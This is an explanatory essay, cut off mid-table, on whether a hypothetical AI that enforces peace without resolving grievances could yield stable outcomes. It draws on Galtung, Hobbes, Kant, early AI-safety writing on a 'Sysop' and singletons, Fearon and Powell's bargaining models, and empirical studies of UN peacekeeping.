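# Can an AI that enforces peace without resolving grievances produce stable outcomes?

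## What would it mean for an AI to enforce peace without resolving grievances?

An AI peace enforcer is a hypothetical system with enough surveillance and force to prevent groups or states from using violence against one another, including by going to war. Writers on advanced AI have discussed the idea since at least 2001, mostly as a remedy for war and the misuse of very destructive technology, and similar ideas in political philosophy are older. Such an enforcer might prevent violence indefinitely without resolving the disputes behind it.

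Suppose two groups claim the same valley. The upstream group has farmed most of it for two generations. The downstream group believes the farmers' grandparents drove theirs off the land. An AI watches the valley through ground sensors and drones, and has authority over every weapon there. It can jam a launcher, bring down an aircraft or close a road. It stops every attack by either side but rules on nothing else, so it draws no border and hears no claims for compensation. After a year without a death, the downstream group is still off the land and still considers the land its own.

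That conviction is a grievance, meaning a group's belief that others have wronged it or are denying it something they owe it, such as land, safety, status or a share of power. The belief does not have to be justified. The upstream farmers may have a grievance too, about raids before the AI arrived.

### What an enforcer does

Keeping the peace can mean four different activities: detecting violence or preparations for it, deterring attacks by threatening a response, standing between the sides so that neither reaches the other, and seizing or disabling weapons. Human forces have tried all four. The UN's *Peace and Security Activities* (2025), a training text for peacekeepers, describes traditional missions as observing ceasefires and separating armies after wars between countries. It also lists mandates to deter forceful attempts to disrupt a political process. Its example of disarmament is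 the Force Intervention Brigade, which the Security Council created in March 2013 to neutralize and disarm the M23 rebels and other armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The valley AI does all four of these activities at once, though each leaves the groups in a different condition. Detection alone stops nobody. Deterrence leaves both sides armed and works only on people who believe the threat and care about the consequences. Separation works even on people who would ignore a threat, but it needs a boundary, and any boundary in the valley will cross land that one side considers its own. Disarmament is the most thorough, but it also makes the groups most dependent on the enforcer, since neither could defend itself if the enforcer failed.

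Peacemaking differs from all of this because it aims to settle the dispute itself through negotiation and mediation, as when the UN appointed the Swedish diplomat Folke Bernadotte as its mediator in Palestine in 1948. Brigadier Michael Harbottle, a former chief of staff of the UN force in Cyprus, complained that the UN's own *Agenda for Peace* of 1992 had blurred the difference by giving soldiers a peacemaking role. He argued that soldiers can only help to end the visible violence, so that diplomats and politicians can work in calmer conditions. Harbottle saw calm as a means to a settlement, whereas the arrangement in the valley provides only calm. UN Peacekeeping's *Terminology*, a page of official definitions, states that experience has shown that peacekeeping, peacemaking and related activities do not address the root causes of a conflict when used in isolation. This is the judgment of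 practitioners, and the page gives no figures to support it.

It is hard for an AI to forbid violence and rule on nothing else, because any ban on force comes with some default about possession. Suppose farmers fence off a disputed pasture and their neighbours pull the fence down at night. If the AI treats only the pulling down as violence, whoever holds the pasture keeps it, and the AI has in effect ruled on ownership. If it treats the fencing as violence too, it has to know whose pasture it was. If it forbids only bodily harm, a group can still ruin its neighbours by diverting the stream. The default will usually favour whoever was in possession when the ban began, so even an AI that declines to judge the dispute affects which side is better off while the dispute continues.

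### Kinds of peace

The usual terms come from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) used "negative peace" for the absence of direct violence, where one person hurts another. The valley in its quiet year is an example. He used "positive peace" for the absence of structural violence, which is the harm that unequal power does without any identifiable attacker. He equated positive peace with social justice. George Washington University's *Negative and Positive Peace Framework* credits Martin Luther King with an earlier version of the contrast. According to *On Johan Galtung's Approach to Peace Studies*, Galtung had described positive peace in 1967 as cooperation and integration between societies. Both justice and cooperation matter in the valley, so a useful definition of positive peace combines them as the absence of violence together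 with relations and institutions that the groups accept as fair. France and Germany, which fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency and an open border, come close to it.

Galtung was wary of research that concentrated on direct violence alone, because he thought it led very easily to an acceptance of "law and order" societies. He compared the violence in such societies to the work stored in a mattress's compressed spring, which shows only when the mattress falls apart. The AI in the valley holds grievances down as the mattress holds the spring. This comparison assumes that grievances keep their tension however long they are held down, and whether they do is an empirical question. Galtung refused to rank negative or positive peace above the other, and thought that a society that managed only one of them had still achieved something considerable.

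Peacekeeping is the deployment of outside personnel to keep a ceasefire or an agreement, usually with the parties' consent, as with Harbottle's force in Cyprus. Peace enforcement is coercion that does not require their consent, such as the no-fly zone that the Security Council established over Libya in 2011. UN Peacekeeping acknowledges that the boundaries between its activities have blurred, but consent still makes a practical difference. In its principles for missions, the UN compares a peacekeeping operation to a good referee, impartial but ready to penalize infractions, and warns that a party may withdraw its consent to a mission that loses its reputation for impartiality. The valley AI is similarly even-handed, but no party can remove it, so what it does is peace enforcement with no end date.

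A frozen conflict is one in which large-scale fighting has stopped but nobody has settled the dispute. Korea is the standard example, since an armistice ended the fighting in 1953 and no peace treaty has followed. Kant argues in the first article of *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a treaty is only a truce if the parties tacitly reserve grounds for a future war, so he would not have called a frozen conflict peace. He had in mind states that are too exhausted to keep fighting and save their old claims for a better opportunity. The valley is an unusual frozen conflict because the two groups need not be exhausted. The AI may have stopped them while each still expected to win.

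### Three meanings of "stable"

Someone who calls the valley's peace stable could mean any of three things:

- Calm under enforcement: no violence occurs while the enforcer is working.
- Resilience to shocks: violence does not return after a shock to the enforcer, such as an outage or a withdrawal, or after a shift in the balance of power between the groups.
- Self-enforcing peace: the peace would hold with no enforcer at all, because no side would gain by fighting.

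The valley has calm under enforcement because the example stipulates that the AI stops every attack, but we can't infer resilience from that. To learn about resilience, an observer would have to see whether people stayed at home or ran for the high ground when, say, the sensor network failed for six hours. Self-enforcing peace is even harder to observe, because an effective enforcer keeps the death count at zero whether the two groups have reconciled or are waiting for their chance to attack.

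A peace can also be stable in one of these senses but not in another. A division of the valley that neither group would gain by breaking today might hold without an AI, then collapse in twenty years when one group has become three times as numerous. That peace was self-enforcing but not resilient to a shift in power. Another peace might survive a short outage only because nobody had time to organize an attack, and then fail if the enforcer were removed permanently.

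Critics of enforced peace worry about what Galtung called latent violence, a condition in which a small challenge would set off considerable killing. He described this as an unstable equilibrium that the mechanisms upholding it do not protect well enough. In the valley, the upholding mechanism is extremely strong but lies entirely outside the two groups.

### From Hobbes to the singleton

The claim that people need an overwhelming power above them to live in peace is most familiar from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the wake of the English Civil War. *Leviathan* (1651) argues that agreements without a sword behind them are mere words, and that everyone should therefore confer their strength on one man or one assembly. Like the valley AI, this sovereign has the power to enforce peace, but Hobbes gave it many more duties. Chapter 18 includes among them making the rules of property and deciding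 all controversies, and Hobbes insisted that these rights are inseparable from command of the armed forces. He reasoned that if nobody decides disputes, each person keeps the right to protect himself by his own strength, which is already the condition of war. On this view, an enforcer that leaves the ownership of the valley open omits something that peace requires.

The argument is weaker against an AI than against a negligent king, because Hobbes assumed that people who keep a right of self-help also keep some ability to use it, and the AI exists to remove that ability. But he did see that calm under a common command can be shallow. He wrote that people who unite under one judgment for a single war start fighting each other once the common enemy is gone. He also described a self-enforcing peace, in which a multitude keeps to justice with no power over it, and called it "peace without subjection,"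 but he dismissed the possibility.

Kant worried about the enforcer itself. In a supplement to the same essay on peace, he preferred a world of separate states, even under constant threat of war, to one in which a single power had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as the territory under one government grows, and that a soulless despotism, after rooting out the seeds of good, finally decays into anarchy. He was objecting to the loss of freedom and also predicting that the universal peace would not last. Part of the prediction rests on the limited reach of eighteenth-century administration, which an AI with sensors everywhere might not share. The other part, that despotism damages its subjects' capacity for good, does not depend on reach. Kant favoured a free federation of states instead, but admitted that even then hostile passions would be in constant danger of breaking out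 again.

The AI version dates from early writing on AI safety. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) responds to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which humanity has become peaceful now that everyone is free, immortal and rich. Yudkowsky thought these conditions would not be enough, because a single aggressor can start a war, and if many independent superintelligences come into being, one of them will sooner or later be an aggressor. He also thought perfect defences would let a community torture its own members without any outsider being able to intervene. He therefore expected a friendly superintelligence to become a "Sysop", a single underlying operating system for the Solar System. A footnote describes a Sysop that stays invisible to a person who dislikes interference until that person tries to turn matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, and the attempt fails.

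The footnote describes something very close to the valley AI. The Sysop of the main text also polices what happens inside communities. In Yudkowsky's sketch, every living person may choose between an equal share of the Solar System and staying on Earth, and a system of property rights would follow. The Sysop would therefore start by enforcing a distribution of goods that it had arranged itself. That much wealth might end many disputes over resources, but people who want their grandparents' valley might not accept a share of the asteroid belt instead. Yudkowsky presented the scenario as a personal opinion that he would drop if someone showed it would not prevent the harms he feared.

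The philosopher Nick Bostrom's more general concept is the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including who gets which territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. The machine might be a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions such as security, almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom also warned that a bad singleton would lack the checks that limit the damage a bad state can do, because no rival could overtake or invade it and its subjects would have no better-run neighbour to flee to or copy.

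He added that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He was describing the stability of the singleton itself, which could rule forever over two groups who would attack each other within a week if it disappeared. Its permanence would prolong the valley's calm under enforcement without making the peace self-enforcing.

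### Evidence from human enforcers

No AI has ever enforced peace, so all the evidence comes from soldiers, police and states. Lessons from that evidence apply only if they would still hold with an AI of the kind described as the enforcer. Findings about why groups attack, or how long they remember a wrong, should still apply because people would be much the same under an AI. But if a peace failed because governments brought their troops home, that finding may not apply, since it concerns the enforcer.

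Many findings mix the effects of enforcement with those of a prior agreement, which can make enforcement look more effective than it is. Peacekeepers normally arrive after the main parties have accepted a ceasefire or peace process and agreed to their presence. If violence then stays low, the agreement may be part of the reason, and the valley AI never had one. Coercive operations are closer to the AI's situation, but the UN usually leaves them to regional organizations and coalitions, whose members have their own interests. Most have also been temporary. The African Union's mission in Somalia, for example, lasted from 2007 to 2022. An enforcer that is coercive, impartial and permanent therefore has almost no historical precedent.

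An AI could also cause harm that human forces were too few to cause. *AI Risks for Sustainable Peace*, an essay from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, argues that people who know they are under constant surveillance censor themselves and withdraw from civic life, which erodes the trust that lasting peace needs. The essay discusses present-day systems such as facial recognition and predictive policing, and its argument is conceptual rather than based on measurements. But it is directly relevant to the valley, where the AI can stop every attack only if it watches everyone, including people who might otherwise meet quietly to talk about the land.

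## Why do groups fight when a bargain would be cheaper, and what does an enforcer change?

War destroys lives and property that both sides value. If two groups could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that outcome in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated this waste as the central puzzle about war. He argued that a good explanation has to show what kept the two sides from finding a settlement both would have preferred, as well as why a group expected to gain by fighting.

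### The bargaining range

Suppose groups A and B are dividing land worth 100 units. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side suffers 10 units of damage. With an even chance of winning, each side can expect 50 minus 10, or 40, from a war. A will therefore accept any share of 40 or more rather than fight, and B will accept any split that leaves A with 60 or less. Fearon calls the splits that give A between 40 and 60 the bargaining range. A 50/50 split is within this range and needs no enforcer, because neither side would gain by attacking.

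In general, both sides prefer a split to war if A's share of the prize is between p − a and p + b, where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of the prize. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so such a split exists whenever fighting costs something. The proof assumes that both sides agree p has a single true value, even if they disagree about what it is. It also assumes that they do not like gambling with their territory and can divide the prize finely.

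Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational groups might still fail to agree on a deal that both prefer to fighting. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He thought a third reason, that the prize can't be divided, was possible but less compelling.

### Bluffing and mistrust

Suppose A and B each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then values war at 60, and no split of 100 units can give both of them 60. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know about their own strength, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. A side may also keep information secret because revealing it would hurt its chances in a war. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they refused real concessions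 over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. According to Fearon, the Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed announcements alone, and explaining the plan might have ruined it.

An enforcer makes mistakes of this kind less dangerous but doesn't correct them. If both groups expect the AI in the valley to stop any attack, it hardly matters which of them would have won. But each might go on believing for decades that it had a 70 percent chance of winning, because they would never fight a war that tested the belief or reach a hurting stalemate (a deadlock so painful that both sides prefer to negotiate) that weakened it.

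A commitment problem arises when a party cannot bind itself not to exploit a future advantage. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without an "effective sheriff," neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Groups face the same problem when striking first brings a large advantage. If whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.65, a first strike is worth 55 to each side, and again no split can satisfy both. An enforcer that reliably stops surprise attacks removes this advantage and restores the range from 40 to 60. Fearon doubted that this problem often causes war by itself, because even the leaders of 1914, who held extreme views about striking first, had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows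 the range and so makes other problems harder to solve.

A more common problem is that one side is expected to grow stronger. Suppose A and B are evenly matched this year, but from next year A would win a war with a probability of 0.8. The land yields 100 units a year, and a war would cost each side 10 units a year from then on. If B fights now, it can expect 40 a year. If it waits, A could expect 70 a year from war and will insist on at least that much, leaving B at most 30. To prevent an attack, A could offer B all 100 units this year. That is 60 more than B expects from fighting, which makes up for only six years of losing 10 a year. A cannot credibly promise more, because it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. If B looks further ahead than those six years, it will attack now.

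B does this because, as Fearon stressed, a declining side fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown, not a later invasion. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism is at work in preventive wars, first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic land such as the Golan Heights. In each case, power shifts so far and so fast that no believable promise can make up for the loss. If A and B are patient, the test is whether the shift is worth more than the total cost of war. Here the shift is worth 30 a year to A, and war would cost the two sides 20.

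An enforcer can remove B's motive to fight by guaranteeing that A will not use its new strength, provided B expects the enforcer to last. By guarding both sides, as the AI does in the valley, it can also spare them the expense of defending against each other. Powell pointed out that a state may choose war when deterring an enemy year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate it. He quoted a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If A and B each had to spend 11 units a year on defence, the total of 22 would exceed the yearly cost of war, and at least one would prefer to fight.

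### Guarantees in civil wars

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, explained the difference as a commitment problem. States can keep their armies after signing a treaty, but the sides in a civil war have to disband theirs and join a single state, which leaves each side unable for a time to enforce the deal or survive an attack. She argued that many of them settle the issues between them but keep fighting because they see no safe way through that period.

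Walter's evidence covers 41 civil wars. In six of them an outside power guaranteed the safety of the sides, and all six ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. Of the other 35 wars, 33 ended in outright victory for one side. Six cases are few, though, and outside powers may have offered guarantees mainly where a deal already looked likely to hold. Walter also noted that a guarantee cannot end a war that the sides still want to fight.

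Walter found across her cases that settlements with weaker political terms had stronger outside force behind them. Sudan's 1972 settlement had little outside backing beyond the word of the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, but it gave the south its own regional government and half the places in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1976 agreement did not address the political and religious differences between the factions, and about 30,000 Syrian troops backed it. Walter counted Lebanon as a success, although historians usually date its civil war from 1975 to 1990. In her view, a lasting settlement takes more than "temporary police protection." Her later book, *Committing to Peace*, argued that groups carry out a settlement when they are guaranteed a share in power as well as security.

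### The growing gap

An enforcer that protects a bargain keeps both sides to terms they chose, but one that only forbids violence keeps them to whatever division exists, even after the groups have changed. Suppose A and B each hold 50 units of land under an enforcer while A grows stronger. Once A would win a war with a probability of 0.8, it would accept no less than 70 units. Without an enforcer, B would do best to concede 20 units, which could leave it with 30, because war is now worth only 10 to it. With an enforcer, B need not concede anything, and the equal split holds only while A expects a penalty of at least 20 units for attacking.

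| A's chance of winning | Value of war to A | A's share in the bargaining range | Penalty needed to hold a 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 to 60 | none |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50 to 70 | none |
| 0.8 | 70 | 70 to 90 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 80 to 100 | 30 |

The expected penalty needed to deter A is what A could expect from war minus what it already has. Enforcement can therefore replace adjustment, but the penalty needed grows with the gap between what a group has and what it could take. If A thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment, the actual penalty at 0.8 would have to be 40.

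The same arithmetic applies to an AI that physically stops attacks. Suppose a blocked attack costs A the usual 10 and changes nothing else, which leaves it with 40. At 0.8, an attack that got past the AI would be worth 70, so A would try one if it thought the AI had more than a one-in-three chance of failing. At 0.9, the threshold falls to one in four. As A grows, the AI therefore has to be more reliable, or at least seem so, to deter it. An enforcer that everyone knew to be infallible could maintain any division, including one that gave B everything.

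Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, used this mismatch to revisit the debate over whether war is less likely between equals or when one side is much stronger. In his model, two states exchange offers, each unsure how costly the other would find a war. The chance of war is zero when each side's share of the benefits matches its share of power, whether or not they are equally powerful. If g is the gap between the two shares, the chance of war in his worked case is g − g² until g reaches one half, and stays at one quarter after that. With an equal split of the benefits, the chance of war is zero between equals, 21 percent when one side would win with a probability of 0.8, and 24 percent when that probability is 0.9. In the 0.8 case, giving the stronger side 80 percent of the benefits would bring the chance of war back to zero.

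Those percentages depend on Powell's assumptions about the costs of war, which are looser than the fixed 10 in the example, but they are lowest at a perfect match under a much wider range of assumptions. His model also keeps power fixed, so it compares gaps of different sizes rather than following one gap as it grows. Knowing the size of the gap would not let anyone predict when a war will start, either. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

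### Claims that no split satisfies

An enforcer works largely by removing the fear of a surprise attack or of betrayal after disarming. It leaves the division itself in place, which one side may reject for reasons that have little to do with power. A grievance concerns what a group believes it is owed, while the bargaining range depends on what the group could take. If A had driven B off 80 units of land and would win a war with a probability of 0.8, the split would lie well inside that range. B would keep the peace because it was weak, but its grievance would be as strong as ever. So even with no AI involved, the theory allows a peace to last without anyone resolving the grievance, as long as the aggrieved side stays weak.

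Fearon argued that groups can make almost any prize divisible by paying each other, trading it against other issues or taking turns. These methods might work even for prizes that seem impossible to split, such as a shrine that two groups claim. He cited Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But he conceded that probably nobody thought of alternating kings in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. He attributed this more to convention and domestic politics than to the nature of thrones.

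Powell went further, arguing that a war over the shrine is itself a lottery. If the shrine is worth 100 and the odds are even, a coin toss is worth 50 to each side, while war is worth only 40 after the losses from fighting. Both sides should prefer the toss, but the loser would have an incentive to ignore the result. Powell therefore treated indivisible claims as another commitment problem, like a contract dispute that the parties could settle by arbitration if the ruling were binding.

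The valley AI could enforce the ruling, but only by taking on the question of ownership. Even then, a believer who thinks it sacrilege to gamble for a shrine would not value the coin toss at 50. Powell cites the political scientist Ron Hassner, who argued that the longer a dispute over territory lasts, the more people see the territory as indivisible. If he is right, a long enforced truce could harden the claims it leaves unresolved.

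### Status, revenge and justice

Scholars such as John Burton, a founder of conflict resolution, objected that many civil wars are about identity and recognition, which groups will not trade away. People also fight to avenge their dead or to undo what they see as an injustice.

The model can account for some of this. Fearon noted that war is wasteful unless the sides enjoy fighting for its own sake, and revenge is close to that exception. Suppose that hurting B is worth 15 to A. At even odds, war is then worth 55 to A, and the range of splits both sides prefer to war shrinks to those that give A between 55 and 60. If B feels the same way, war is worth 55 to each and the range disappears. An enforcer could still maintain a 50/50 split with an expected penalty of only 5 on either side for attacking, unless those seeking revenge had stopped caring about penalties.

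Status is harder to fit into the model when it means rank, because one group can rise only if the other falls, though an apology or a reserved seat in parliament can sometimes serve as compensation. Justice is the hardest to fit. In the model, 60 units have the same value however a group got them, but people often refuse a generous offer from someone they regard as a thief. A modeler can account for that refusal by lowering the offer's value to the group, but doing so whenever a war breaks out makes the model impossible to refute. The model also holds motives fixed, whereas life under an enforcer might change them. Decades of calm could weaken the wish for revenge, or each penalty could create a new grievance against the enforcer.

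Walter's data give Burton's objection less support than one might expect. Neither ethnic nor religious division had a statistically significant link to whether a civil war ended in a settlement. Wars over stakes that looked easy to divide ended in a settlement only slightly more often (two of ten) than wars over stakes that looked impossible to divide (four of 23). But there were only eight settlements in all, so her test could easily miss a moderate effect, and an ethnic label is a poor measure of how much people want revenge or recognition.

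Treating each group as a single actor also hides leaders who benefit from wars while others bear the losses. Fearon left them out of his model, though he thought them very important in practice. Powell showed how they could prevent a bargain that would benefit both groups. Suppose a faction keeps everything A earns while it is in office, and has a 50 percent chance of staying in office after a peace deal but a 90 percent chance after a victory. An equal split of 100 units is worth 0.5 × 50, or 25, to the faction. If A has an even chance of winning, a war that destroys 20 of the units is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 80, or 36. A penalty spread across all of A might not deter such a faction, so the enforcer would have to penalize the people who order the attack.

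## Do peacekeepers reduce violence while they are there?

Bargaining theory predicts that an outsider can help two enemies keep a truce by making attacks worse for the attacker and surprise more difficult. Peacekeeping missions partly test this prediction. The UN has set up about 70 missions since 1948, according to *Effectiveness of Peacekeeping Operations* (Di Salvatore and Ruggeri, 2017), a review of the quantitative research. Most statistical studies find that civil wars are less likely to restart while peacekeepers are present. There is much less evidence about missions that impose peace by force, as the AI in the valley does.

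### Hard cases and easy cases

In raw totals, peacekeeping appears to make almost no difference to whether war resumes. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, followed 115 spells of peace in or after civil wars since 1944 through the end of 1999. War between the same parties resumed after 42 percent of the ceasefires without peacekeepers and 39 percent of those with them. For UN missions alone, war resumed slightly more often with peacekeepers than without.

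These totals are a poor guide because nobody assigns peacekeepers at random. If they go mainly where both sides already want peace, a simple comparison will exaggerate their effect. But a comparison will hide their effect if they go to the most dangerous places, just as comparing death rates would make hospitals look harmful because their patients are sicker.

Fortna found that missions with the parties' consent tend to go to the harder cases. Peace usually lasts longer after one side has won outright. Peacekeepers went to only 11 percent of the wars that ended that way, compared with over 60 percent of those that ended in a treaty and over 78 percent that ended in an informal truce. Among conflicts since 1989 with no clear winner, war resumed in eight of the 16 without UN peacekeepers and eight of the 23 with them.

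Selection can also make peacekeepers look more effective than they are. They rarely go to countries with large armies, and leaders who are only waiting for a chance to attack have a reason to refuse an intrusive mission. Researchers can control for a treaty or a death toll, but they have no data on how much each leader wanted peace. Timing creates a similar problem. *In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) cites earlier research showing that peacekeepers tend to arrive in an area after violence there has peaked, when it might have fallen anyway.

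### How large is the effect?

Fortna modeled the risk of war returning at each point, given that peace had lasted until then. She held ten other factors constant, including how the war ended, how many people it killed and how developed the country was. Between 1989 and 1999, the risk was 68 percent lower while peacekeepers were present, or 49 percent lower for UN missions alone. Over the whole period from 1947, the estimated reduction was 32 percent, which could be due to chance. These figures measure a mission's effect only while it is deployed. When Fortna also counted peace that held after missions left as part of their effect, the reduction since 1989 rose to 84 percent.

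Her statistics for the years after 1989 come from only 51 cases, few for a model with so many variables. She also defined peace as the absence of renewed war between the same parties, so a spell of peace could include smaller-scale killing or a war against a new faction. A lower risk of renewed war is therefore a weaker result than the valley's year without a death.

Fortna's later book covered 60 civil wars that reached a ceasefire between 1989 and 2000, about half of them with UN peacekeepers. According to Craig's *Pay for Peace* (2007), the book's main finding was that peacekeepers cut the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80 percent.

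Other researchers using similar data did not always agree. Doyle and Sambanis (2000) judged success two years after each war and found strong evidence for multidimensional missions, which add civilian work such as running elections and rebuilding institutions. They found no effect from traditional missions of lightly armed soldiers. In Fortna's results for the 1990s, traditional missions did best. Amitabh Dubey applied more sophisticated methods to Doyle and Sambanis's data and found that peacekeeping had no significant effect on how long peace lasted. There were only seven or eight missions of each consensual type after 1989, so one or two relapses into war can change the ranking. The data are therefore stronger evidence that peacekeeping helps than of which type helps most.

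Gilligan and Sergenti (2008) dealt with selection by comparing each conflict where the UN intervened with a similar one where it did not. This method, called matching, makes the results depend less on the assumptions of a particular statistical model. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri list the 2008 study among the few that test both whether peacekeepers shorten wars and whether they prolong peace. The study found that UN missions prolonged peace after civil wars but had no effect when they arrived during the fighting. This matters for the AI because it might have to stop a war that neither side had agreed to end.

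Peacekeeping missions may still reduce the killing in wars they can't end. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon counted peacekeepers month by month, whereas earlier studies had mostly recorded only whether a mission was present. In their 2014 study, more troops were associated with fewer battle deaths in ongoing civil wars, but more police and observers were not. Their 2013 study found that civilians were also safer where the UN had sent more troops and police. Monthly data make it easier to tell whether troops arrived before violence fell, but the UN still chooses where to send reinforcements, so the association may not be causal.

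Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020) studied changes in troop numbers that were unrelated to the wars themselves. African states take turns on the Security Council, and while they are members the UN sends more peacekeepers to the places they favour. According to Zeng's summary, the extra peacekeepers led to fewer civilian deaths in the following month. This is some of the better evidence that peacekeepers cause violence to fall.

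Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, estimated how much UN peacekeeping reduces conflict by preventing wars, limiting them, ending them and stopping them from restarting. They built a statistical model of how countries move between levels of conflict to simulate 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In the simulations, spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates led to up to two thirds less major conflict than no peacekeeping, and 150,000 fewer deaths. In a summary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), they estimated that shutting down all UN peacekeeping in 2001 would have left three or four more countries in major conflict by 2013. The simulations assume that the correlations in the historical data are causal, so any error in how the model handled selection would also affect these estimates.

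Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the research on peacekeeping in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They acknowledged well-known problems with the missions, but concluded that the link between peacekeepers and lower violence was strong enough for scholars to move on to how, when and why peacekeeping works. TimesLIVE's *UN peacekeeping in Africa is working better than you might think* (2022) counts more than a dozen quantitative studies showing that peacekeepers protect civilians, but also reports that they often increase human trafficking and transactional sex.

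### Weaker results at the local level

If peacekeepers work by making individual places safer, a town with a base should be safer than a similar town without one. Mvukiyehe and Samii (2021), in *Peacekeeping and development in fragile states*, tested this in Liberia after its civil war. They used the mission's planning data to identify communities that had been similarly likely to receive a base, then compared those that got one with those that didn't. In the working-paper version, Mvukiyehe reported that they found no evidence that bases made communities more secure.

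The result is evidence against the idea that peacekeepers build peace from the bottom up, but it doesn't show whether they kept Liberia as a whole from returning to war. If the mission restrained national leaders, towns with and without a base would both have benefited, and comparing them would not reveal that benefit.

Zeng's study covers all of Africa from 1994 to 2020. It divides the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and compares squares within the same country and year. Before peacekeepers arrived, deadly conflict was becoming more likely in the squares that would receive them. After they arrived, the yearly chance of such conflict fell by about 10 percentage points at first and by about 20 points ten years later. The average chance in those squares was 19 percent.

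Deaths did not clearly fall. Zeng's preferred method showed a drop of about 15 percent in the year peacekeepers arrived, which could have been due to chance, and deaths were higher eight to ten years later, when many peacekeepers had left. Zeng suggests that peacekeepers can deter fighting from starting but are too weak and too restricted to do much once a serious battle is under way. An AI that could disable weapons would be strong enough to intervene at that stage.

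### How a weak force can keep a truce

Peacekeepers can prevent wars even though they would lose a battle against most of the armies they stand between. In *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004), a study of missions between states, Fortna argued that a ceasefire holds mainly because each side expects the other to hit back if attacked. War can return if one side decides it would gain more than it lost by attacking, if either side fears that the other is about to strike, or if a small incident leads to a chain of reprisals. Peacekeepers can reduce each of these risks.

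Peacekeepers make attacking a little harder by standing in the way and watching for preparations. They also make it harder for an aggressor to pose as the victim, which matters to a government that depends on foreign aid or military support. But Fortna considered them a weak physical deterrent and thought they would be powerless against a determined attack.

Peacekeepers can also reduce fear. When each side accuses the other of firing first, a neutral investigator can distinguish an attack from a reprisal. A government's consent to observers is also some evidence that it wants the truce to last, because a government that plans to attack soon has more to lose by admitting them. Withdrawing consent is some evidence that it plans to attack.

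Fortna thought that controlling accidents might be peacekeepers' most important contribution in conflicts between states. Suppose a farmer in the valley shoots at a wild pig near the boundary and wounds a herder. The herder's group can ignore the shot and look weak, or shoot back and risk a battle. In the Global Issues interview *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works* (2011), Fortna said peacekeepers offer a third option, which is to lodge a complaint and let the peacekeepers investigate. They can also bring the local commanders together and arrange for both to pull back without losing face.

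In civil wars, peacekeepers may have to deal with spoilers, meaning leaders or factions who gain from renewed fighting and try to wreck the peace. Excluding them can mean cutting off their income. In Sierra Leone, for example, peacekeepers took control of important diamond-mining areas, and diamonds can fund a war. Fortna told Craig that in Mozambique the UN instead paid rebel leaders not to return to war. Government officials there also profited from the thousands of foreigners who rented homes and spent money, and knew this income would stop if the fighting resumed.

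In *Power in Peacekeeping* (2019), Lise Howard, a political scientist at Georgetown University, groups such methods into persuasion, inducement and coercion. Persuasion changes what people want or believe without material pressure, as when a mission convinces voters that a ballot will be secret. Inducement offers or withholds benefits such as money, jobs and recognition. Coercion limits what people can do, through force or the threat of it. ADF's *Studies U.N. Missions Prove to Be Successful* (2023) reports Howard's argument that missions succeed most often through persuasion and inducement. It describes her example of Namibia, which is now a stable democracy after colonial rule, genocide and war.

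In an interview for UN Geneva's *Does UN Peacekeeping Work?* (2022), Howard said that two thirds of the missions completed since the Cold War had carried out their mandates and left. This figure involves no comparison with similar countries that never had a mission, so it is weaker evidence of an effect than the studies with controls.

Matanock and Lichtenheld's *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (2022) provides statistical support for her emphasis on inducement. They recorded which UN missions between 1989 and 2012 made political, economic or legal benefits conditional on complying with the peace process. In El Salvador, for example, the rebels could become a legal political party once they had demobilized. The risk of renewed conflict was consistently lower with missions that used such incentives, whether or not those missions were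 also authorized to use military coercion. Matanock and Lichtenheld concluded that coercion was neither common nor necessary.

### Missions with authority to use force

Fortna compared missions that depended on consent with enforcement missions, which are usually larger and better armed. In the last two columns below, 1 is the risk of renewed war without peacekeepers, so 0.5 would mean half that risk while a mission was present.

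| Type of mission | Cases since 1989 | Cases where war resumed | Relative risk, 1989–1999 | Relative risk, 1947–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
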